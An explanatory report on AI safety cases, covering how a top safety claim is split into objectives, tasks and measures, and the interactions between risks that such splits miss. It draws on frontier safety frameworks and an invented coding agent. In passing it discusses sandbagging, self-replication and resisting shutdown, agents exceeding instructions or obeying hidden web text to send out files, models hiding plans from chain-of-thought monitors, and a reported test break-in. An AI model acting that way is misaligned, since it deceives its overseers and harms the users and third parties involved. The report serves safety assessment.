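# Splitting AI safety cases into objectives, tasks and measures, and the interactions this misses

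## What a safety case is and why it is split into parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them for their regulators. Since 2024, researchers, governments and a few companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults in it, and decision-makers such as a board or regulator read the result.

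Every safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot plan an attack on a power grid". The top claim is the overall statement of safety that the case is meant to support. An argument is the reasoning that connects claims to one another or to the evidence, such as an explanation of why certain test results, if sound, make a claim believable. Evidence is what someone has observed or measured, such as test scores, incident logs or the reports of people hired to attack the system. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth component, scope, which covers who can reach the system, through what channel and with which safeguards (anything meant to prevent or limit harm) in place. Their sketch of a safety case leaves a margin for a year of improvement through better prompting and tooling, and the developer must make a new case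 once the model has improved beyond its margins.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the definition of a safety case in British Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A set of test reports or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case. Buhl and colleagues insist that the top claim be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best methods available" describes a process, and a model can go through excellent tests and still be dangerous.

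### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, and critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. In several industries, including offshore oil, a regulator must now approve a safety case before licensing a facility.

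A Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, wrote in 2009 that a safety case that starts from the conclusion that a system is "acceptably safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy and make readers overconfident instead of showing them what is not known. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

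Serious work on safety cases for AI began in 2024. That year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described what Buhl and colleagues, following them, call an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. AISI started a programme of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any then in existence, and said that nobody could yet write a full case for such models. It also noted that Anthropic's plans included "affirmative cases" for a future level of capability, and that Google DeepMind's included a safety case that a red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards) would validate. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI later argued in *Safety Cases* that safety cases could help companies meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies had promised to publish safety policies.

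In 2024 AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. That argument has become weaker, at least for cyberattack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI judged that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Developers of such a model can no longer argue that it is incapable of cyberattack, so their safety case has to rest on safeguards or on the model's own behaviour, both of which are harder to test than a lack of skill.

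### An invented agent, and one chain from claim to number

Suppose a company sells a coding and research agent to other firms. The agent writes and runs code, reads scientific papers and has access to the web. It has three safeguards: it is trained to refuse dangerous requests, its code runs on an isolated machine, and a second model monitors what it does. The company and the agent are invented, as are all the numbers given for them in this report.

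The company's top claim is that, over a year of sale to firms with these safeguards in place, the probability of severe harm is below 1 in 1,000. It defines severe harm as an event that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. It then divides the claim into three objectives, an objective being one part of the top claim:

- The agent gives no serious help to makers of biological weapons.
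- The agent gives no serious help to people who attack computer systems.
- The agent does not itself take seriously harmful actions that its developer did not intend (the problem known as misalignment).

The company tests whether an objective holds by giving the model tasks. One task for biological weapons consists of 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed. The company uses a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, so that refusals do not hide its ability to answer. A measure is the number taken from a task, together with the rule for interpreting it. Here the number is the share of answers that a panel of biologists judges good enough to act on. The threshold is the value at which the company must act, and the company has set it at 50%, the score of working specialists on the same questions. The model scores 38%, which is below the threshold, so the company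 records the task as passed and cites the result as evidence for an inability argument.

Getting from the objective to the measures is fairly mechanical, but arguing from the measures back to the objective takes judgement at every step, because 38% is not a probability of harm, let alone a probability per year. Somebody has to argue that a model below the specialists' score adds little to what a would-be attacker can already do, and then that this addition is small enough to keep the risk under 1 in 1,000. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has the same gap. Its objective is a probability below one in ten million a year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Its evidence consists of a risk identification report, a consultation of experts on where to draw the red lines, capability tests, outside red-teaming and a forecast of later improvements. All of these are relevant, but none of them produces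 a frequency anywhere near one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that they do, and say that the sketch only illustrates the form.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

Safety engineers usually draw a case as a diagram, and two notations dominate. Goal structuring notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, where Tim Kelly developed it further, and has been a published standard since 2011. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) takes its name from its three kinds of node. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses CAE for AI and puts under "argument" such things as breaking a claim into sub-claims or letting a test stand in for the harm itself. The invented agent's case would look like this in each:

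| Part of the case | In the example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Severe harm below 1 in 1,000 a year | Rectangle ("goal") | Ellipse ("claim") |
| Setting | Sold to firms, web access, three safeguards | Box with rounded ends ("context") | Usually in the wording of the claim |
| Reason for the split | Argue separately over three sources of severe harm | Parallelogram ("strategy") | Rounded box ("argument") |
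| Objective | No serious help to makers of biological weapons | Rectangle ("goal") | Ellipse ("claim") |
| Test result | 38% on 200 laboratory questions | Circle ("solution") | Rectangle ("evidence") |

Arrows in GSN run down from a goal to whatever supports it, while in CAE they usually run up from the evidence. More importantly, CAE puts an argument node between a claim and its sub-claims, where the author can explain why the sub-claims should be enough, though the author can also leave it nearly empty. GSN lets an author draw sub-goals directly under a goal with no strategy between them, and even when there is a strategy, it often records only how the author divided the goal.

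Neither notation makes a weak argument stronger. Ibrahim Habli and Kelly warned in 2007 that a GSN diagram only depicts a safety case and is not the case itself. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants' charts were yards long and had become an end in themselves. AISI is unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases, because it expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about the experiments.

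### Safety cases and frontier safety frameworks

Most of what AI companies have published about severe risk takes the form of frontier safety frameworks rather than safety cases. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that lists severe risks, thresholds and the safeguards each threshold requires. A threshold in these frameworks is typically a level of capability, not a test score. The early frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares also set out when to test a model and when to halt its development or deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

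A framework is a policy for all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The two overlap when the company applies its framework to a particular model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents for this step: a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how the company designed and verified its protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

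That comes close to a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues argue that showing a developer followed its framework is not enough. The case must also justify the framework by explaining why a system below all the thresholds is safe enough to deploy. For example, a framework with one threshold for biology and another for cyberattack rests on the assumption that a model below both is acceptable. A safety case must state that assumption as a claim and defend it.

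Frameworks also go out of date. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. It has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by Californian and European Union law.

### Who uses or promises safety cases in late 2026

OpenAI has made the most explicit commitments. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) should continue without structured safety documentation. It said this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star". The accompanying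 guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks later on 18 November, used firmer language. It lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. At each stage the company evaluates whether the protections together are sufficient. This is the right thing to evaluate, though also the hardest.

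The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the September guidelines a good aspirational list. He doubted that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and said he still worried about "the enumeration pattern". A safety case must show that the listed precautions are sufficient.

Leaders of two AI companies proposed something similar under other names around the start of December. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a law that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI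 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Why developers split the claim

Nobody can test "severe harm has a probability below 1 in 1,000 a year" directly. Most people who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen can't judge a network intrusion, and few in either group study whether a model deceives its developer. Biology tests use graded questions, cyberattack tests use practice networks, and misalignment tests use long records of the agent's actions. Splitting the case lets each group work with its own methods. It also gives each claim an owner, so that when a safeguard stops working, the company can trace which claims relied on it and whom to ask. AISI adds that reviewers find holes more easily in a detailed sketch of one part of a case than in a high-level argument about the whole.

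OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors shows the same division of labour. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, and Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, with access to safety case documentation. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It has divided that question into four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.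 Each claim is a manageable piece of work, but the third depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected one. Mowshowitz also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

A safety case can fail even when each of its parts passes. Suppose the invented agent has met all three objectives. The biologists tested it without web access, so they learned what the model knows by itself. The security team set its monitor to stop attacks that could do widespread damage, and treated the theft of a single document from a poorly protected server as minor. Then a customer's employee has the agent take an unpublished laboratory protocol from a university's server and asks it to work out why the procedure keeps failing. With the protocol, the agent can answer questions it would have got wrong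 in the biologists' test, and the theft is too minor for the monitor to stop. Both teams met their objectives, but neither was responsible for testing the two steps together. This is one kind of interaction, in which the combined risk of two things differs from what their separate assessments imply. In other kinds, the evidence for one objective depends on another, a single event defeats several safeguards, or training for one objective changes the result for the next.

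## Dividing the top claim into objectives

In the invented company, two competent teams missed the stolen protocol because theft belonged to one objective and biology to another. A different division might have let them catch this harm but miss another. To compare divisions, a reviewer can check whether every route to severe harm falls under at least one objective, whether some routes fall under two, and what else must be true for the objectives together to establish the top claim.

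That extra statement is the side claim, and every split needs one. For the invented agent, the side claim is that if all three objectives hold, the probability of severe harm over the year is below 1 in 1,000. In symbols, with T for the top claim and O₁, O₂ and O₃ for the objectives, this is (O₁ and O₂ and O₃) → T. Evidence for O₁ alone does not support the side claim. A critic can refute it by describing a likely enough way for all three objectives to hold and severe harm to happen anyway, such as a customer using the agent to make a chemical weapon.

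Overlap usually does less damage than a gap. Two teams that test the same route may catch each other's mistakes. But overlap causes problems when each team believes the route is the other's job, or when the company counts the same harm twice in adding up its risks.

### How safety engineers state the side claim

In 2014, Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova proposed building the arguments in CAE diagrams from five standard blocks. One block, decomposition, replaces a claim about a whole with claims about its parts. It includes a side claim, where the author explains why the property of the whole follows from the properties of the parts, given how they fit together. This is easy for some properties, such as weight. If a machine has ten parts and none weighs more than a kilogram, the machine weighs at most ten kilograms. But safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, since two chemicals can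 each be harmless in their own tanks and explode when a pipe connects them.

In the late 1990s, Tim Kelly published patterns, or reusable fragments of argument, for goal structuring notation. In his pattern for dividing a system by function, the author states a goal for the safety of each function, then adds a goal that either the functions are independent of one another or the interactions between them are not hazardous. The author therefore has to take a position on interactions and support it. Kelly's pattern for dividing by hazard does not require this. The author argues that the developer has dealt with every identified hazard, so the argument covers an interaction only if somebody has already identified it as a hazard.

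The AI companies' frontier safety frameworks have no equivalent of Kelly's extra goal, so a reader has to go through their wording to find out what a company has committed to on interactions.

### By field of harm

Most frameworks divide severe risk by field. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and treats misalignment more tentatively. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

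The main advantage is that specialists can turn a field into concrete thresholds and tests. A test for "severe harm" in general would be much harder to write. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps a novice with only a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. Domain experts then write tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release.

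OpenAI decides which fields deserve this treatment with five criteria. It tracks a capability if the risk that the capability creates is:

- plausible, in that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, in that tests exist, or could exist, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
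- net new, in that nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, in that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying that it did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need solutions at the level of society. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, the "Research Categories", partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The severity criterion alone would exclude an event at the invented company's limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion. The last criterion excludes slow, repairable harms, however large they grow.

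The measurability criterion could keep a harm that needs two capabilities off the list, even if nobody had judged that harm to be small. People who build tests mostly work within one field, so such a harm will often have no test. OpenAI also words the criteria for one capability at a time, so two capabilities that are tolerable separately but dangerous together have no obvious place on the list.

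The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, uses a different list, though the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. Its categories match the four in the European code. Manipulation is included again, though the company calls its approach exploratory and does not yet estimate the probability or severity of that risk. Self-improvement now falls under loss of control instead of having its own category. The threshold for severity is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI therefore published two lists within about 13 months, for different purposes, that differ on which fields count, so a list's official status does not show that it is complete.

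### What OpenAI's frameworks contain on interactions

The Preparedness Framework recognises several links between categories, mostly in its tables:

| Provision | OpenAI's wording | Bearing on interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High threshold | A model that bypasses safeguards "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" | One capability could defeat the protections in every category |
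| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) | Behaviour "undermining the validity of such evaluations" | Test results in any category may depend on the model's honesty |
| Undermining Safeguards | Safeguards case must "be robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity" | A finding about misalignment changes what the company must show about misuse |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories" | The definition leaves out combinations |

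The cybersecurity entry applies to a model that also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI is describing what can be called a shared cause, one event that defeats several safeguards counted as separate. This became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, the cyber result also affects the biology objective wherever protection against biological harm relies on isolation or monitoring that the model might get around.

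The entry on replication, by contrast, covers a model that survives on its own, copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources. If a model did this by breaking into servers, it would be using a tracked capability, so the definition excludes that case and leaves it to the cyber team. This prevents overlap, but it is safe only if the cyber team, whose thresholds concern attacks, also looks for a model copying itself.

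None of this creates a general duty to assess interactions. To select safeguards, OpenAI starts with one capability threshold, identifies the plausible ways the associated risk could arise, and finds safeguards for each. A conscientious team could include a combined route such as the stolen protocol, but nothing in the procedure prompts it to. OpenAI does consider overall risk in its rule on competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area, as long as this does not meaningfully increase "the overall risk of severe harm".

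The required protections also differ by category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that cyber was the only category to trigger misalignment safeguards. A model that reaches High only in biology must have strong safeguards against misuse before external release, but the biology entry requires none against misalignment. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards for a model at High in any category, but only as a "potential response".

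The Frontier Governance Framework has even less about interactions in its rules for accepting risk. OpenAI commits to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", adding safety margins, and documenting why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Interactions between risks would fit well among those conditions, but OpenAI doesn't mention them. The European code is somewhat more explicit, because it includes a risk's tendency to trigger other risks among the features that can make it systemic.

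### By source of the harm

A company can instead divide the top claim by the source of harm. Google DeepMind researchers used four categories in 2025: misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm; misalignment; mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations and systems acting together, with no single one at fault.

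Defences tend to differ by source. A company can stop a malicious user by refusing requests or closing an account, but neither helps much against a model that acts on its own. OpenAI therefore considers "separate safeguards" for a malicious user and for a misaligned model within each field of harm. A division by source is also easier to make complete, because a company can start with two opposites that cover every case at that level, such as harm that somebody intended and harm that nobody intended.

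The division may still have put a harm in the wrong place. Suppose a malicious customer asks the invented agent for a moderately sensitive document, and the agent, expecting to find a better version elsewhere, breaks into a second server that the customer never mentioned. This harm depends on both a bad user and an agent that exceeds its instructions. Neither team has covered it, because the misuse team assumed that the agent does roughly what users ask and the misalignment team studied agents working for honest users. Outside reviewers have found that an actual assessment failed to cover this kind of combination.

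The boundaries between sources of risk also move. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, once listed these sources as misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compared versions and found that the list had changed to manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. He wanted four headings because he thought misaligned goals and execution errors should stay separate. The first two new headings overlap. If hidden text on a web page tells an agent to send a customer's files to a stranger, that is manipulation by a third party, but the agent's readiness to obey a web page is also a failure of the model. The teams responsible for the two headings could each reasonably leave the problem to the other.

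Structural risks are the hardest to assign to anyone. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists six problems neglected by the first version of Anthropic's framework. Two of them are that a collection of models, or a model embedded in a larger system of AIs, might trigger a catastrophe, and that a model might contribute to one indirectly, through a long chain of causes. A safety case about one company's system can state its assumptions about everyone else's, but the company has little control over whether those assumptions remain true.

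### By type of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguished four types of argument, including the inability argument described in the previous section. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model attempted one. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not attempt one even though it could. In a deference argument, meant for a more distant future, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have good reason to believe.

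OpenAI's list of possible claims about a misaligned model fits the same scheme. "Lack of autonomous capability" is an inability argument. Two claims are about trustworthiness: that the model applies human values in new settings, and that it follows even vague instructions. Effective oversight and a design that denies the model the access it would need to do harm are forms of control.

When the top claim is divided by type of argument, the arguments can substitute for one another, whereas the objectives for biology and cyberattack must both hold because a failure of either is enough for disaster. For example, if the model cannot plan an attack, it matters less whether it would try. The side claim is therefore that, for every route to severe harm, at least one argument holds and no single event defeats all the arguments that cover that route.

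The second half of that statement is hard to support because the types depend on each other. An inability argument uses test scores, which are weak evidence if the model is sandbagging. The argument therefore depends on the model being trustworthy, or on testers being able to draw out abilities it is hiding. This is a dependent premise, an interaction in which the evidence for one objective is valid only if another objective holds. OpenAI proposes either using a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The upper limit works even when nobody can tell whether the model is sandbagging.

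In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template, drawn in CAE, that shows an inability argument for cyberattack in more detail. The top claim is that the AI model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this claim by risk model, an account of who might attack what and how the AI would help. They turn each risk model into proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. Finally, they specify the test conditions, such as the tools the AI model has, and attach the results.

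Each step down needs its own side claim. The developer must argue that the list of risk models is complete, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real attack, and that the testers got the model's best performance. The template also has a branch for novel attacks, which existing risk models do not describe. Its claim is the hardest in the template to support, because developers can only design tests in advance for attacks that somebody has already thought of. A developer can reply that a model unable to carry out known attacks is unlikely to invent better ones. This is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less convincing as known attacks become easy for models to carry out. OpenAI says that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

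The template covers only cyberattack. A company could write a similar one for biology and complete both without error, but it would still need a side claim above the two, which neither template would contain.

### By hazard and by subsystem

Feakins and colleagues urge developers of frontier AI to divide the top claim by hazard, as established safety engineering does. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm if outside circumstances are unfavourable. For a railway, one hazard is "two trains on the same section of track". Engineers then work backwards to every combination of events that could cause the hazard, whichever department those events belong to.

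For the invented agent, one hazard would be "an unauthorised person obtains from the agent a working method for growing a dangerous pathogen". The method could come from the stolen protocol or from the agent's own knowledge, so a single team would look at both. Dividing by hazard is better here than dividing by field, because the analysis starts from the harmful condition rather than from the test that a group of specialists knows how to run.

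Dividing the top claim by hazard depends heavily on the list of hazards. A railway signal has a few functions, and engineers have decades of accidents to learn from, whereas customers can use a general-purpose agent for whatever they think of. The company can keep adding hazards without a clear sign that the list is complete, and the more specific each hazard is, the less likely the list is to cover the next unexpected one.

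Clymer and colleagues would have the developer divide the system itself. They use "macrosystem" for the whole deployment, including the AI models and the people and equipment around them. The developer defines the macrosystem and its setting, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the deployment, and breaks the macrosystem into subsystems. It then assesses each subsystem acting alone and, in a separate final step, the harm subsystems could cause by interacting. This final step serves the same purpose as Kelly's extra goal, but it is harder to overlook because it is a stage of the work rather than a sentence in a table.

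The invented agent has at least three subsystems: the model, the isolated machine that runs its code, and the second model that monitors it. Engineers can easily say who is responsible for the machine. But most of the capability that worries the company is in the model, and nobody knows how to split a trained model into one part for biology and another for breaking into computers. Dividing the claim by subsystem is therefore useful for assessing containment but much less useful for assessing what the model can do, so a company would probably need to combine it with another kind of division.

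### By layer of safeguard

OpenAI's recent documents on training and deployment divide safety into layers of protection, starting with its September guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company uses alignment to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, security to limit what the system can reach, and monitoring to detect worrying behaviour so that people can respond.

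In its November post, OpenAI describes four layers of defence: alignment, sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. During training, when it cannot yet depend on alignment, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Inside the sandbox the model has restricted privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Alignment and system-level controls matter more in deployment, when the model has wider access. OpenAI calls this layered approach defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

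Layers are convenient to build and test, and one layer can protect against many harms. As with types of argument, the side claim is that at least one layer must hold for each harm. OpenAI's check of the protections as a whole at each stage comes close to this claim, but the argument that would show they are sufficient for a particular model is a separate and much longer document.

Several of OpenAI's practices show how closely the layers depend on each other. For example, monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and they catch cheating more easily when the model writes down its plan. If training penalised the model for what it wrote there, the model might learn to leave the plan out. OpenAI therefore recommends, according to The Indian Express, that the automated graders used in training should not see the chain of thought. This guards against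 training meant for one objective changing the result for another. It is a good rule for one interaction, but a list of such rules isn't an assessment of interactions in general.

Containment also depends on how quickly monitoring leads to a pause. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods run in full, the activity continues for an hour. Containment has to hold for that hour, or the harm has to be slow enough that the delay doesn't matter. A monitoring team could meet both targets every time and still fail to stop a ten-minute attack.

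OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may well be the only way to keep up. But if the defending model and the model it monitors were trained similarly, they could share a weakness, and layers of defense that look separate on a diagram might fail together.

### Applying the tests to the invented agent

The invented company divided its top claim in two ways at once without noticing. Biological weapons and cyberattack are types of harm, whereas misalignment is a source of harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also mixes the two, listing loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattack. This guarantees some overlap, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network on its own initiative belongs under both cyberattack and misalignment. The company should make one team responsible for such cases and tell the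 other team.

The three objectives do worse on coverage, because they omit chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and any severe accident that the company doesn't count as misalignment. The company could add an objective for "any other route to severe harm", much as the cyber template adds a branch for novel attacks. Reviewers would then at least see that the evidence for that objective was thin.

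Changing the division would have changed what happened to the stolen protocol:

| Division | Possible parts for the agent | Where the stolen protocol falls |
|---|---|---|
| Field of harm | Biology, cyberattack | Between the two |
| Source | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Entirely under misuse |
| Type of argument | Inability, control, trustworthiness | The inability argument fails once the agent has the protocol, and control has to stop the harm |
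| Hazard | An unauthorised person obtains a working method for growing a pathogen | Under one hazard, if somebody has listed it |
| Subsystem | Model, isolated machine, monitor | In the interaction between the model and the monitor |
| Layer of safeguard | Refusal training, isolation, monitoring | Past the monitor, and past refusal training if each request looks harmless |

Dividing by source will probably bring back the old boundary one level down, when the company tests for misuse and assigns biology to biologists and intrusion to security specialists. Dividing by hazard does better on this example, partly because the example is now known. This one example doesn't show that either division is best for every system. A company with enough resources could draw up the case under two divisions and look for harms that are easy to place in one and awkward to place in the other.

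The wording of the objectives matters as much as the choice of division. Read literally, "the agent gives no serious help to makers of biological weapons" covers help that relies on a stolen document. This makes the side claim easier to defend, but the biologists' 38% does not establish the objective, because they tested the model without web access. The company could narrow the objective to "the model, using only what it knows, gives no serious help", which the score supports much better. The side claim would then be false, because the agent on sale has web access. Both versions have the same gap, and the wording only determines whether it lies between the test and the objective or between the objectives and the top claim.

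A side claim that the company could defend would be longer than the original. In it, the company would state that the objectives, including the one for other routes, cover every route to severe harm that it and its reviewers could identify. It would also state that each objective holds for the agent as sold, with its web access and safeguards, and that the remaining risks together stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. Following Kelly, it would add either that the routes are independent or that it has examined how they interact and found the result acceptable. The biologists' test supports almost none of these statements.

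## Choosing tasks and measures for each objective

The biologists at the invented company tested the model with a set of questions, and they gave it no web access because answers are easiest to mark when the model works alone. Choices like this, which a team makes before the model answers anything, largely determine what the result can prove.

### From a route to harm to a number

To get from its objective on cyberattack to a measure, the security team has to do five things:

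1. Describe a route to severe harm: who attacks, what they attack and how the agent helps them.
2. Find the steps on that route that the attackers cannot already manage, so that the agent would have to do them.
3. Build proxy tasks that stand in for those steps and are safe to run.
4. Fix the scoring rule, the agent's tools, the number of attempts and the threshold before the model sees a task.
5. State how far the result carries, by naming the version of the model, the tools, the users and the period it covers.

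The cyber template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes one such route, in which a model helps a person without technical expertise become as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Under the template, developers start with the easiest routes, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that models find the same things easy as people do. A model could well fail a routine step and succeed at a specialist one.

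The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves hidden text as proof. The developer can use expert opinion or the scores of people whose skill is known to argue that the results would carry over to a real network.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check the proxy itself. Researchers describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and test whether results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks that are also safe to run. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data before extending the prediction to less similar tasks. An R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation in results unexplained, which is a low bar for a claim about severe harm. The last step, from safe tasks to the dangerous one,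 also remains untested.

For misuse, the team has to decide whether to test the model or a person using it. Vaccaro and colleagues would compare the model alone, people with the model, and people with ordinary tools such as web search. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it). If 10% of novices finish a task using web search and 30% finish it using the invented agent, U is 3. If some people finish with the agent and nobody finishes without it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

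The ratio makes different tests comparable, but it doesn't show how many people succeed. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a U of only 3. Yet the second rise adds 100 times as many successful attackers. A company should report both rates along with the ratio.

### Why the threshold comes before the test

A team that sees a score of 38% before it chooses the pass mark can easily find reasons to allow scores up to 40%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers file their study design and planned analysis before collecting data. They suggest that national AI safety institutes keep these files under restricted access, because the designs could help an attacker.

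They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. Small trials often produce "no significant difference" even when a real difference exists. If two of ten novices succeed with the agent and one of ten without it, the difference is not significant, but the trial could easily have missed a large uplift. In an equivalence test, researchers instead decide in advance on the largest effect they could tolerate, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger.

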